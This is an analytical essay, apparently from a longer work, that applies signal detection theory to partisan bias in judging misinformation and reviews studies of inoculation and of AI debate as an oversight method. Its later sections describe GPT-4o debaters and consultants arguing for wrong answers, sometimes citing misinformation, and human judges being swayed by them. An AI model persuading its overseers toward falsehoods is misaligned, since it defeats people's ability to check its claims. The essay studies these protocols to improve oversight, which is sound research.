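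In the second study, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the relevant information, stated support for the proposition was about 7% higher in the group that had to defend it than in the group that had to oppose it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue may do more than partisanship to trigger motivated reasoning. But both studies measured support for policies, and someone can judge facts fairly while voting with her party.

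### Self-affirmation and confidence

Gawronski and colleagues tried to test the two explanations against each other in their third experiment, with 384 Democrats and 367 Republicans. Participants ranked a list of personal values and characteristics. Half then wrote about why their most important one mattered to them (self-affirmation), and the other half wrote about a time when they had failed to live up to it (self-threat). Everyone then did the same task as in the first experiment, with updated headlines.

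If people favour congenial claims to protect their self-image, affirming that self-image beforehand should reduce the bias. But self-affirmation also makes people more confident in their opinions, so if the bias comes from prior beliefs, self-affirmation should increase it. In the threshold formula, if a judge with a d′ of 1.09 moves from priors of 58% for congenial claims and 42% for uncongenial ones to 65% and 35%, her acceptance bias almost doubles, from 0.59 to 1.13.

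Neither prediction came true. Self-affirmation made people feel better about themselves (3.75 against 3.34 on a five-point scale) and more confident (4.17 against 3.88), but their bias was practically the same as after self-threat (F = 0.05).

Gawronski and colleagues foresaw that the two effects might cancel out, so they planned an exploratory analysis to look for each separately. Among people who judged truth, those who were more confident in their views showed more bias (standardised coefficient .168, p = .005). Those who felt better about themselves showed slightly less bias, but this result was inconclusive (−.111, p = .062). Neither confidence in one's views nor feeling good about oneself was significantly related to bias in sharing decisions.

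Multiplying these coefficients by the effects of the writing task suggests that self-affirmation raised bias by about 0.06 standard deviations through confidence and lowered it by about 0.05 through self-feelings. The experiment could not have detected effects that small even if only one had been present, so its main result is weak evidence against either explanation.

Gawronski and colleagues cautiously conclude that the link with confidence favours the Bayesian explanation. In their first experiment, people who considered themselves good at spotting made-up news also showed more bias in their truth judgments. But the researchers did not manipulate confidence separately from self-feelings, and strong partisans may be both more confident and more eager to defend their side. Thaler also argues that motivated reasoning makes people overconfident. If so, confidence could be a result of the motive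 rather than a sign of its absence. Personality traits that should go with each explanation haven't helped much to choose between them either, since Hubeny and colleagues found none with a robust link to the bias.

### Has motivation already shaped the priors?

Even if partisans judge headlines exactly as Bayes' rule requires, they may have acquired their priors through wishful thinking. Someone who has spent years dismissing bad news about her party will sincerely think that such news is usually false. When she rejects the next story for that reason, she reasons correctly from her prior, but her earlier dismissals had already distorted it.

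There is some evidence for this. On political topics, Thaler's participants trusted false messages more than true ones, by about 6 percentage points. They showed no such preference on neutral topics. A false message always points away from the right answer, so a person who believes it moves further in the direction of her existing error. Thaler interprets the result to mean that the wish that makes the message attractive had also helped cause the original error.

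*Group Identity and Belief Formation*, a set of online experiments about the 2020 presidential election, found that group loyalty affected what people believed at the start, which sources they avoided, and how much weight they gave to new information compared with their existing beliefs. Avoiding sources matters here because a person who hears only one side can end up with a badly skewed prior without misjudging anything she reads.

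A defender of the Bayesian explanation can reply that a one-sided prior needn't come from a wish. People grow up among relatives and neighbours who mostly agree with each other, and trusting them is often reasonable. Thaler himself lists different starting beliefs and different news sources as ordinary reasons for political disagreement. Also, if a wish could have shaped the prior at any time in the past, no experiment on present verdicts could count against that explanation.

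The defender can also say that the judge has to use the beliefs she has. If she thinks that 58% of congenial claims are true, ignoring this would make her verdicts less accurate as far as she can tell, however she came to think so. This seems right about the individual verdict, but she should still ask whether the 58% is correct. She could keep a record of which stories from each side turned out to be true, and a judge who wants to be right should be willing to change her thresholds if the record doesn't support them.

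## Which quantity lies behind false beliefs, and what changes each?

Acceptance bias, whether or not it is rational, can lead people to believe false claims. So can poor discernment and a low general threshold (the average of a person's thresholds for congenial and uncongenial claims). Psychologists have studied which of these three quantities best predicts who believes false claims, and have run experiments to see what changes each.

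### Predicting who accepts false headlines

Gawronski and colleagues combined the data from their four experiments (2,423 participants) and used each person's discernment (d′) and acceptance bias to predict how many false headlines that person accepted. But both predictors are calculated partly from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of false headlines a person calls true. If a participant misreads a false congenial headline and calls it true, her false-alarm rate and acceptance bias go up and her d′ goes down. The scores would therefore be correlated even if participants differed only by chance.

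To avoid this, the researchers split the headlines into odd- and even-numbered halves. They calculated discernment and bias from one half and the false-alarm rate from the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the analysis. A slip on an odd-numbered headline can't affect a score calculated only from even-numbered ones. The table gives both results as standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the outcome changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

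| | Discernment | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Believing false congenial headlines** | −.066, −.019 | .379, .440 |
| **Believing false uncongenial headlines** | −.085, −.102 | −.401, −.337 |
| **Sharing false congenial headlines** | −.053, .015 | .612, .604 |
| **Sharing false uncongenial headlines** | −.045, −.041 | −.114, −.106 |

Acceptance bias predicted belief in false headlines much better than truth discernment did. People with more acceptance bias believed more of the false headlines that fit their political views and fewer of those that conflicted with them. Greater discernment was associated with less belief in false headlines, as expected, but for headlines that fit people's views, this association was statistically significant in only one of the two pooled analyses and in none of the four experiments analyzed separately.

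Bias strongly predicted sharing false congenial headlines but only weakly predicted not sharing uncongenial ones. This is probably because people who share almost nothing have a bias score near zero and also share no falsehoods, while a high score requires sharing a good deal. Part of the .61 therefore probably reflects how willing people are to share anything. The regression left out the general threshold, so it can't separate this willingness from bias.

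Hubeny and colleagues did include the general threshold. In their first study, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines, and in their second, 222 people, mostly British, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. With the same odd-even split, all three quantities predicted belief in false claims in both studies. The general threshold was the strongest predictor overall for political headlines but the weakest for vaccine statements, where discernment was a stronger predictor than it had been for politics.

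### Why the strongest predictor changes

The signal detection model itself explains most of this. If discernment is the same for both kinds of claim, the formulas for the false-alarm rate become

z(FA, congenial) = −d′/2 − c + bias/2

z(FA, uncongenial) = −d′/2 − c − bias/2

where c is now the general threshold. One unit of discernment lowers belief in congenial falsehoods exactly as much as one unit of bias raises it, and one unit of the general threshold counts double. Nobody needs an experiment to establish these weights, because they follow from the definitions. What the data add is how much people differ in each quantity. A quantity that varies little from person to person can't predict who believes more falsehoods, however much it matters for each of them.

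We can check this by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation Hubeny and colleagues report for that quantity. The table compares the results with the average absolute value of their coefficients.

| | Weight × spread, politics | Coefficient, politics | Weight × spread, vaccines | Coefficient, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discernment** | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| **General threshold** | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
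| **Acceptance bias** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The proportions are very similar. The numbers themselves nearly match partly by luck, since the coefficients also depend on the spread of the outcome and on noise. The general threshold predicted political beliefs so well because people's thresholds varied twice as much for politics as for vaccines. The regressions therefore mostly describe how varied each sample was.

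Gawronski and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that their explanation is circular. They reply that any good explanation must logically imply what it explains, and that this is a problem only if what is explained also implies the explanation. It doesn't here, because a high false-alarm rate can come from poor discernment, strong bias or both. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that the fault with the larger coefficient causes more false beliefs.

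Chance also affects the comparison. A score's reliability is roughly the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people rather than luck. In Hubeny and colleagues' first study, reliability was .68 for discernment, .91 for the general threshold and .75 for bias. If those figures describe scores from all 80 headlines, scores from half of them would have reliabilities of about .52, .83 and .60. Noise of that size would weaken a simple correlation most for discernment (by about 28%), then for bias (23%) and the general threshold (9%). Correcting for this wouldn't change how the three quantities rank. In the vaccine study the reliabilities were .85, .71 and .70, so noise would weaken correlations with discernment the least.

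The same problem probably affects the pooled analysis by Gawronski and colleagues. They calculated discernment and bias by adding and subtracting the same four z-scores, so both measures contain about the same amount of chance error. If people differ less in discernment than in bias, as they did in both of Hubeny and colleagues' studies, chance error makes up a larger share of the variation in discernment scores.

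Individual coefficients were also unstable, evidently depending a great deal on which 40 claims the researchers used for the prediction. In the political study, the coefficient of bias for congenial falsehoods was .14 when even-numbered headlines predicted odd-numbered ones and .37 the other way round. In the vaccine study, the coefficient of discernment for uncongenial falsehoods was −.42 in one direction and −.04 in the other.

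A fault that everyone shares doesn't show up in these regressions at all. Take the judge from the third section who has the average truth scores in Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment. Here is what would happen if we removed her bias or doubled her discernment:

| | False congenial accepted | False uncongenial accepted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As she is** | 48% | 20% | 34% |
| **No acceptance bias** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
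| **Twice the discernment** | 36% | 13% | 25% |

Partisan bias mainly affects which falsehoods a person believes. The number depends mainly on her discernment and on how readily she accepts claims in general. Without the bias, she would believe different falsehoods but nearly as many, while better discernment would reduce the total. But if most of the falsehoods she sees suit her politics, as they may on a social media feed full of like-minded people, removing the bias would also reduce the total.

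In both of Hubeny and colleagues' studies, people who reflected more and were more open-minded were better at discerning true claims from false ones. But none of the 15 traits the researchers measured was reliably related to the general threshold or acceptance bias.

### More time to think

Reflective people might be better at telling true headlines from false ones because they think harder about each one, or because years of checking facts have taught them more. Only the first explanation implies that slowing people down would help. In their second experiment, run in June 2021, Gawronski and colleagues told half of 730 Democrats and Republicans to give their first reaction to each headline within seven seconds, and asked the rest to read carefully and think, with no time limit. Within each group, half judged whether the headlines were true and half decided whether to share them. The careful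 group took about 14 minutes to finish the study, compared with 10 for the others.

Among those who judged truth, the careful group was better at telling true headlines from false ones, by about 0.3 between-person standard deviations (F = 7.91, p = .005). An earlier experiment by other psychologists had found a similar benefit, but unlike this one, it showed the headlines' sources, so careful readers may have just paid more attention to those. For sharing decisions, the improvement was smaller and not significant. It also didn't differ significantly from the improvement in truth judgments, so it is unclear whether reflection helps with sharing.

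Reflection also made people slightly stricter in general (p = .032). As Gawronski and colleagues had predicted, it had no significant effect on acceptance bias. They gave the experiment 95% power to detect a small effect across truth judgments and sharing decisions together. For truth judgments alone, the result (F = 0.73) still allows for a change of up to about a third of the average bias. So the experiment shows that a little more thought doesn't remove the bias, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

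Sultan and colleagues changed only the time available. They gave half of their participants six seconds per headline, slightly less than the median of 6.9 seconds in a pilot study. Participants earned £0.05 for each correct verdict but nothing for a late one. Time pressure lowered d′ from 1.44 to 1.17 and accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. The general threshold hardly moved, with an estimated change of 0.05 (95% credible interval from −0.02 to 0.13).

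Congeniality still influenced verdicts under time pressure. If bias came from a hasty reaction that people correct when they have time, it should have been much weaker in people with no time limit, but neither experiment shows any sign of this. The experiments used different headlines, and Sultan and colleagues showed the source of each one, so the agreement about discernment is fairly good evidence that hurrying reduces it. The loss is modest, however, and most people in both time-limited groups could still tell true headlines from false ones to some extent.

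### Judging a headline before sharing it

One popular explanation for why people share false news is that they don't think about whether it is true. Gawronski and colleagues tested a remedy in their fourth experiment, with 569 participants. All participants decided whether to share each of 60 headlines, but half first had to judge whether it was true.

Answering that question first improved discernment in sharing, but only from an average d′ of 0.03 to 0.09 (p = .017). The effect on thresholds was much larger. The general threshold rose from 0.74 to 1.24, and acceptance bias fell from 0.88 to 0.48. A person with the average scores in each group would share the following percentages of headlines:

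| | Shared without judging truth first | Shared after judging truth |
|---|---|---|
| **True congenial** | 39% | 18% |
| **False congenial** | 37% | 14% |
| **True uncongenial** | 12% | 7% |
| **False uncongenial** | 12% | 7% |

The prompt mainly made people share less. Sharing of congenial headlines dropped by more than half for both true and false ones, so a researcher who counted only the false ones would wrongly report a great success.

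Gawronski and colleagues had predicted no change in bias, but it fell. They point out that people became stricter mainly about headlines that suited their side. This may be a real improvement, but people who already shared few uncongenial headlines had little room to share fewer. With 15 headlines of each kind, the highest possible c is 1.83, and the average for uncongenial headlines was already 1.18 without the prompt. Some of the reduction may also come from people who stopped sharing altogether, since their bias score is zero.

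The experiment also couldn't test whether the prompt made people less biased about what is true. Participants who judged truth first had an acceptance bias of 0.80 in those judgments, but the other half never judged truth, so there was no comparison group. Those who judged truth first had a d′ of about 0.56 when they judged truth and 0.09 when they decided, moments later, whether to share the same headline. Inattention can't explain that gap, because they had just considered whether the headline was true but gave their answer little weight when deciding whether to share the headline.

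Gawronski and colleagues call this prompt heavy-handed, and its small effect on discernment may explain why researchers using subtler prompts have sometimes found none. In this experiment, the effect on discernment didn't differ significantly between the parties and was, if anything, slightly stronger among Republicans, although another group had argued that such prompts work only for liberals. Self-affirmation had no detectable overall effect on either discernment or bias.

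### The dispute over inoculation

Inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. Participants receive a warning and examples of misleading content, with an explanation of what is wrong with them. They learn to look for signs such as polarising rhetoric, conspiratorial reasoning and appeals to emotion. The format is often an online game, such as *Bad News*, or a short video.

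The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that reports of these experiments typically emphasised that people identified more misinformation afterwards. That can happen without any learning. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1.09 and a neutral threshold rejects 71% of false headlines and accepts 71% of true ones. If a game only raises her threshold by 0.4, she will reject 83% of the false ones but accept only 56% of the true ones, and her d′ will not change.

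Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham argued in 2023 that this had happened. They used ROC curves to reanalyse graded ratings from eight of the proponents' studies, and found that the games had made people more sceptical of both true and false news but had not improved discernment. Stafford also describes a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who independently collected new data and found the same pattern.

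Proponents of inoculation responded with a much larger reanalysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. They concluded that both games and videos help people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them generally more sceptical or credulous.

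Both sides accept that counting the misinformation people catch is not enough, so they no longer disagree about what to measure. But Simchon and colleagues had four times as many experiments, including tests of videos, and also used a different method, a hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates the effects in all the experiments together. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham may have missed a small improvement because they had less data. The games may also work less well than the videos, or the two methods may give different results from the same ratings. Applying both methods to the eight original studies and then to all 33 could help narrow down the explanation.

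Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from the proponents' own extended research group, so they could share a flaw that a large number of participants wouldn't average out. He has no evidence of such a flaw, but suggests that the misleading items in the experiments may have had clear but unrealistic signs of manipulation, which people could learn to spot without getting better at judging ordinary news.

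This worry relates to the choice of ground truth. Simchon and colleagues contrast reliable with unreliable news, and say inoculation aims to help people tell credible from manipulative content. True stories can use emotional language, and false ones can be written in a neutral style. Someone trained to distrust emotional language would do well on a test in which most unreliable items are emotional. On a test with neutral falsehoods and emotional truths, the same training could lower their d′.

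The researchers' interests deserve some weight too. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the larger reanalysis, also wrote what Stafford calls the key paper on modern inoculation theory, so they would like inoculation to work. They preregistered the reanalysis and published the data and code, so critics can check it. The critics have published several papers that question the games, so they aren't neutral either. Stafford says the new results moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works, but he still sees room for doubt until someone explains why independent researchers got a different answer. His view seems about right. The larger reanalysis is good evidence that people discern better on the proponents' own test items, but weaker evidence about other news.

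### A second meta-analysis of prebunking

Another group of researchers compared inoculation with alternatives including media literacy lessons, prompts to consider accuracy and payments for correct answers. Their paper, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, is a network meta-analysis, which uses shared control groups to compare treatments that researchers may never have tested directly against each other. The main analysis covers 19,260 participants. An extended analysis, which includes measurements before the training and weeks later, covers 30,530.

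Its extended results are less favourable to inoculation. If training works, the gap in d′ between trained people and controls should widen from before the training to just after it. For inoculation, the gap changed by an estimated −0.11 (95% credible interval −0.30 to 0.09), so there was no detectable improvement. For media literacy lessons, it widened by 0.27 (interval 0.01 to 0.53). Over the following four weeks, inoculated people's d′ also fell by 0.22 relative to controls (interval 0.11 to 0.33). Their own scores hardly changed, but the controls' scores rose by 0.18, perhaps because the later headlines were easier.

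These estimates are hard to reconcile. If inoculation gave people no advantage at first, a loss of 0.22 would leave them worse at telling true claims from false ones than people with no training, which is hard to believe. More likely, the two estimates come from different experiments.

The meta-analysis also has less data on inoculation. Only 729 people in the main analysis received it. The extended analysis has 2,711, plus 1,466 who received inoculation with feedback on their answers. To combine studies with different scales, the researchers converted graded ratings into "true" or "false", which discarded the graded information that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham relied on. Where a scale had a midpoint, they treated midpoint ratings as missing and excluded the participants who gave them, which removed people who were unsure. They lost 27.68% of participants overall. The sensitivity analysis,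 which repeats the calculations on 12,331 participants, contains no inoculation studies, so it can't be used to check the inoculation results.

### What happens to acceptance bias

The debate over inoculation has been about discernment and the general threshold. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that the studies behind the 2023 reanalysis didn't vary whether the news suited participants' beliefs, so nobody could calculate acceptance bias from them. The inoculation games might have increased it.

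Acceptance bias can rise even if the general threshold doesn't change. Suppose the invented judge plays a game that teaches her to look for manipulation, and she looks for it mostly in news from the other side. Her threshold for uncongenial claims might rise from 0.29 to 0.50, while growing confidence in her own side's news lowers her threshold for congenial claims from −0.29 to −0.50. Her general threshold would still be zero and her d′ would still be 1.09, but her acceptance bias would rise from 0.59 to 1.00.

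Gawronski, Nahon and Ng recommend that researchers find out which fault leads people to accept false claims in a given setting, then choose a remedy for that fault. To evaluate the remedy, researchers should test whether people accept fewer false claims. They should then establish which of the three quantities changed, and this requires the balanced design. On this view, a remedy can be worthwhile without improving discernment, as long as it doesn't make discernment worse.

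## What have debate experiments with opinionated judges measured so far?

Researchers can test debate between two AI systems as they do reflection or inoculation, by measuring whether it improves discernment, shifts the general threshold or reduces acceptance bias. Much of the earlier evidence can't show whether debate reduces acceptance bias, because it comes from reading comprehension tasks, and few people have strong prior views about a passage they haven't read. Rahman and colleagues report that non-expert judges in this earlier work reached up to 88% accuracy. For their own study, they chose judges for their opinions and had them rule on claims about COVID-19.

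### Judges, claims and sessions

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific, a platform for online studies, about the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks. People counted as sceptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. After several rounds of filtering, 68 judges remained, 34 sceptical and 34 with mainstream views.

The claims came from an existing dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model well behind today's best, screened them for plausibility and for whether people's existing beliefs might affect their first judgment. The researchers then picked 121 by hand, including the claims that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients hospitalized with COVID-19 and that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

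In each session, the judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of arguments and questions, the judge gave a final verdict and confidence rating. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant. It could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but judges saw only the arguments. A session took about 11 minutes.

There were 448 usable debate sessions and 448 usable consultancy sessions, but the researchers did not assign judges to the two formats at random. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them back for debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised, which could account for some of debate's advantage.

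### Accuracy under the two protocols

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All judges** | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| **Mainstream** | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| **Sceptical** | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges' final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. Debate judges were slightly more accurate to begin with, so debate's advantage is smaller when measured by improvement in accuracy, at about 14 points for mainstream judges and about 2 for sceptical ones.

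The 4.7 points are the gap between two groups of sessions that include judges who started out right, although the abstract presents them as the benefit of debate for sceptical judges who start out wrong. The text gives p = 0.2 for this gap, while a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The value in the text must be closer to correct, since a simple comparison of 69.0% of 216 sessions with 64.3% of 221 gives a p of about 0.3.

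Rahman and colleagues also used regressions to compare the belief groups. The odds of a correct verdict for mainstream judges divided by the odds for sceptical judges came to 0.70 in consultancy (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10) and 1.10 in debate (0.71 to 1.71). The researchers suggest that debate may equalise the two groups while consultancy favours sceptics. But the test for a difference between the protocols gave a ratio of 1.55 (0.87 to 2.74), so the data don't establish that debate helps one group more than the other.

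The final version of the paper, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds human judges on climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The COVID-19 figures are unchanged, so the 10 is presumably the COVID-19 result and the climate advantage was about 4. The climate result is a useful replication, but it suggests that the first estimate was high for contested claims in general.

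### Debate protected right answers

A judge can end up more accurate because she corrects more of her mistakes or because she abandons fewer right answers. The published percentages and session totals are enough to work out how often judges kept their first answer:

| | Kept a right first answer | Kept a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate, all judges** | 84.8% | 55.2% |
| **Consultancy, all judges** | 69.1% | 54.3% |
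| **Debate, mainstream** | 86.6% | 56.6% |
| **Consultancy, mainstream** | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| **Debate, sceptical** | 82.8% | 53.7% |
| **Consultancy, sceptical** | 74.8% | 51.1% |

Judges kept wrong first answers about equally often in debate and consultancy. Debate's advantage came almost entirely from judges abandoning fewer right first answers. The difference was clearest among mainstream judges, who abandoned 36% of their right answers in consultancy and 13% in debate.

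This is probably because somebody in a debate always defends the judge's first answer. In consultancy, a judge who starts out right may face a consultant who argues against her answer, with no opponent to point out the flaws in his argument. Judges in that position gave up the right answer in 71 of 140 sessions (51%). When the consultant supported a right first answer, judges gave it up in only 14 of 135 sessions (10%). Debate judges gave up a right first answer in 43 of 283 sessions (15%).

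Having an opponent also made judges less likely to correct their mistakes. Judges who started out wrong changed their minds 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the truth, but 45% of the time in debate, where another AI system defended their mistake. A consultant who reliably argued for the truth would therefore correct more mistakes than a debate. Debate is attractive because nobody knows in advance which consultants will argue for the truth.

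For people with strong opinions, confident mistakes matter most. Among judges whose confidence in their first answer was 70 or more, debate corrected 33.3% of wrong answers and consultancy corrected 41.9%. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.29), but it gives no evidence that debate is better at changing the minds of people who are confidently wrong. Among judges whose confidence was 40 or less, debate corrected 61.5% and consultancy 53.6%, which was also not a significant difference. Debate was better than consultancy at preserving right answers at every level of confidence.

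### Changes in confidence

Rahman and colleagues also measured how far confidence moved towards the truth, so becoming surer of a wrong answer counts as a loss. Debate produced average gains of 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptical ones. After consultancy, sceptical judges gained 6.9 points, which could be due to chance, and mainstream judges lost 12.6. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong throughout, confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy, compared with 9.9 after debate.

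Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. This was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy.

Neither score is good in absolute terms. Someone who answered "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, so the consultancy judges' ratings were worse than no information. The debate judges did only slightly better than 0.25, and would have scored 0.21 if they had all said "70% sure" in every session. The scale may be part of the problem. A judge who thinks their answer to a true-or-false question is less than 50% likely to be right should choose the other answer, but some judges gave ratings of 40 or less. They may have used the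 scale to express a feeling of certainty, in which case the Brier score penalises them for misunderstanding it. This affects both protocols, so the comparison between them is more informative than either score.

### Why accuracy by belief group doesn't measure bias

Mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate after debate, but they had also been almost equally accurate before it, when each had only their own opinions to go on. Their similar accuracy after debate therefore doesn't show that debate overcame their biases.

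That early similarity has at least two possible explanations. Prior views may have had little influence on how people judged these claims, many of which favour neither side. For example, neither a sceptic nor a believer in vaccines has an obvious stake in whether men produce more antibodies. Alternatively, both groups may have favoured claims that suited them and still been similarly accurate, because favouritism can leave accuracy unchanged, as it did for the invented judge.

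The improvement from 63.2% to 70.1% is equally ambiguous. Suppose half the claims are true, half of each kind suit the judge, and her two thresholds are equally far from zero. Any of these changes would then produce exactly that improvement:

| | d′ before | d′ after | Acceptance bias before | Acceptance bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She discerns better** | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **She loses her bias** | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.9 | 0 |
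| **She discerns better but becomes biased** | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the judge ends up accepting 57% of false claims that suit her and only 43% of true claims that don't. Someone who looked only at her accuracy would consider the debates a success.

Only the balanced design from the first section could show which row is closest to the truth. Rahman and colleagues implemented half of that design by balancing true and false claims across participants, but their main results give the share of correct verdicts without separating true claims from false ones. They also don't code which belief group each claim favours. They screened claims for whether beliefs might influence the verdict, but didn't record in which direction.

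Their regressions have the same limitation because they predict whether the verdict was correct, not whether the judge accepted the claim. If the judge's belief group is the only predictor, such a model can show that one group does worse, but not whether that group discerns less well or has an acceptance threshold that happens to suit these claims poorly. The models also have no random effects for claims, so the results might differ with another set of 121 claims.

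### A reanalysis of the consultancy sessions

One table in the paper comes closer to the necessary comparison. It divides the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant argued for or against the judge's first answer, and by whether the consultant was right. If accepting the consultant's answer counts as a "yes", the hit rate is the share of right answers that judges accepted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted. The values of d′ and c below are calculated here from the published percentages and are not part of Rahman and colleagues' analysis.

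| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All, consultant agreed** | 89.6% | 81.1% | 0.38 | −1.07 |
| **All, consultant opposed** | 74.7% | 50.7% | 0.65 | −0.34 |
| **Mainstream, agreed** | 91.2% | 90.7% | 0.03 | −1.34 |
| **Mainstream, opposed** | 77.5% | 60.5% | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| **Sceptical, agreed** | 88.1% | 72.3% | 0.59 | −0.89 |
| **Sceptical, opposed** | 72.1% | 39.1% | 0.86 | −0.15 |

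For all judges together, the threshold was 0.73 higher when the consultant opposed the judge's first answer than when he agreed with it (95% interval about 0.5 to 1.0, treating sessions as independent). Average d′ was about 0.5, so whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer affected acceptance more than whether he was right. The difference in d′ between the two rows could easily be due to chance.

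Mainstream judges who already agreed with the consultant accepted his answer about 91% of the time, whether he was right or wrong. After three rounds of questions, they showed almost no ability to tell his right answers from his wrong ones (d′ = 0.03), but this estimate is very uncertain because the wrong-consultant group had only 43 sessions.

Mainstream and sceptical judges favoured their first answers by similar amounts (0.83 and 0.73), but they differed more in how readily they believed the consultant. Mainstream judges accepted the consultant's answer in 78% of sessions and sceptical judges in 67%. When the consultant was wrong, they accepted the answer in 71% and 53% of sessions. This may be why consultancy hurt mainstream judges and not sceptical ones. People who distrust official advice on vaccines may also be slower to trust an AI adviser, which is useful when the adviser is wrong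 half the time. The difference is unlikely to be chance if sessions are independent, but the sessions came from only 34 people in each group, and a few very trusting judges could have produced much of it.

### Were the judges too stubborn?

Preferring one's first answer can be reasonable, because first answers were right 61% of the time. Consultants who agreed with the judge were therefore right in 60% of sessions, and those who opposed her were right in only 37%. By the formula in the section on rationality, the best threshold for agreeing consultants is −1.07, which is what judges used. For opposing consultants it is +0.81, but judges used −0.34, as if an opposing consultant was right about 55% of the time.

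Judges switched to the opposing AI consultant's answer in 133 of 223 sessions, 62 times correctly and 71 times wrongly, so they would have done slightly better by keeping their first answers. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the consultant frequently triggered resistance, but these counts suggest that judges were too easily persuaded by a fluent AI system that contradicted them.

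The same calculation works for debate if "yes" means keeping one's first answer. Judges' d′ for telling their right first answers from their wrong ones was 0.90 in debate and 0.39 in consultancy. Their threshold for keeping an answer in debate was −0.58, almost exactly the −0.60 that would have given the most correct verdicts. In consultancy it was −0.30, and the best threshold would have been about −1.2. On this evidence, debate made judges better at recognising when their first answers were right, and they kept those first answers about as readily as they should have.

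There are two good reasons not to treat these numbers as measurements of acceptance bias as defined earlier. First, a judge's first answer need not suit her politics or her view of the pandemic. A sceptic may call a claim about masks true because she remembers reading it, and the consultant who agrees with her is then defending a claim that doesn't suit her views. Second, a bias towards claims that suit sceptics could already affect the first answer, before the AI systems say anything, and this analysis would not detect it.

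Sorting sessions by the judge's first answer also changes what d′ means. A consultant who agreed with that answer was right only if the judge had already been right unaided, and wrong only if she had already been wrong. Sorting therefore removes her initial ability to judge the claim from d′, which then measures only what she learned afterwards. With the sessions pooled, judges accepted 83.9% of right consultants and 62.6% of wrong ones, a d′ of 0.67.

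The percentages also pool judges. Some may have accepted nearly everything and others very little, which would make the pooled d′ lower than a typical judge's. Debate has no equivalent of the agreeing and opposing rows, because the judge always hears both sides. The figures for keeping a first answer can be compared across protocols, but the debate judges were chosen for thoughtful engagement and might have abandoned fewer right answers in consultancy too.

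### AI judges with human beliefs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges. They gave GPT-4o personas that combined the age, education, politics and COVID-19 views of their human participants. The debaters knew the persona, and could adapt their arguments to it, in only one of the two versions.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters** | 78.5% |
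| **GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters** | 77.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, no persona** | 70.7% |
| **Human judges** | 70.1% |
| **GPT-4o, no persona** | 69.8% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona-based judges could provide more reliable oversight than people. The judges' accuracy is encouraging, but it is odd that a persona should improve it, since telling a model that it is a 50-year-old who distrusts vaccines gives it no new information about viruses. The persona may lead the model to weigh the arguments more critically, or the longer prompt may change its behaviour in a way unrelated to the beliefs described. Without knowing which, it is hard to tell whether the improvement would carry over to other topics.

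The personas were supposed to imitate people with particular beliefs, and the evidence that they did is weaker. The researchers gave AI judges the same claims and protocol as the human judges and counted how often the verdicts agreed. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. In debate, agreement was 67.9% without personas and 66.1% with them. For sceptical judges in debate, it fell from 70.4% to 64.8%. That drop may be chance, but a persona that captured how a sceptic thinks should have raised agreement.

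Rahman and colleagues test these figures against 50%, the agreement expected from coin tosses. That standard is too easy, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree. A human who is right 70.1% of the time and a persona-based AI judge that is right 78.5% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. For the AI judge without a persona, the expected agreement is 58%. The persona-based judge exceeds its expected agreement by about 5 points and the plain one by about 10, and some excess would occur anyway because some claims are hard for everyone. These results give little evidence that the persona-based judges made the same mistakes as the people they were modelled on.

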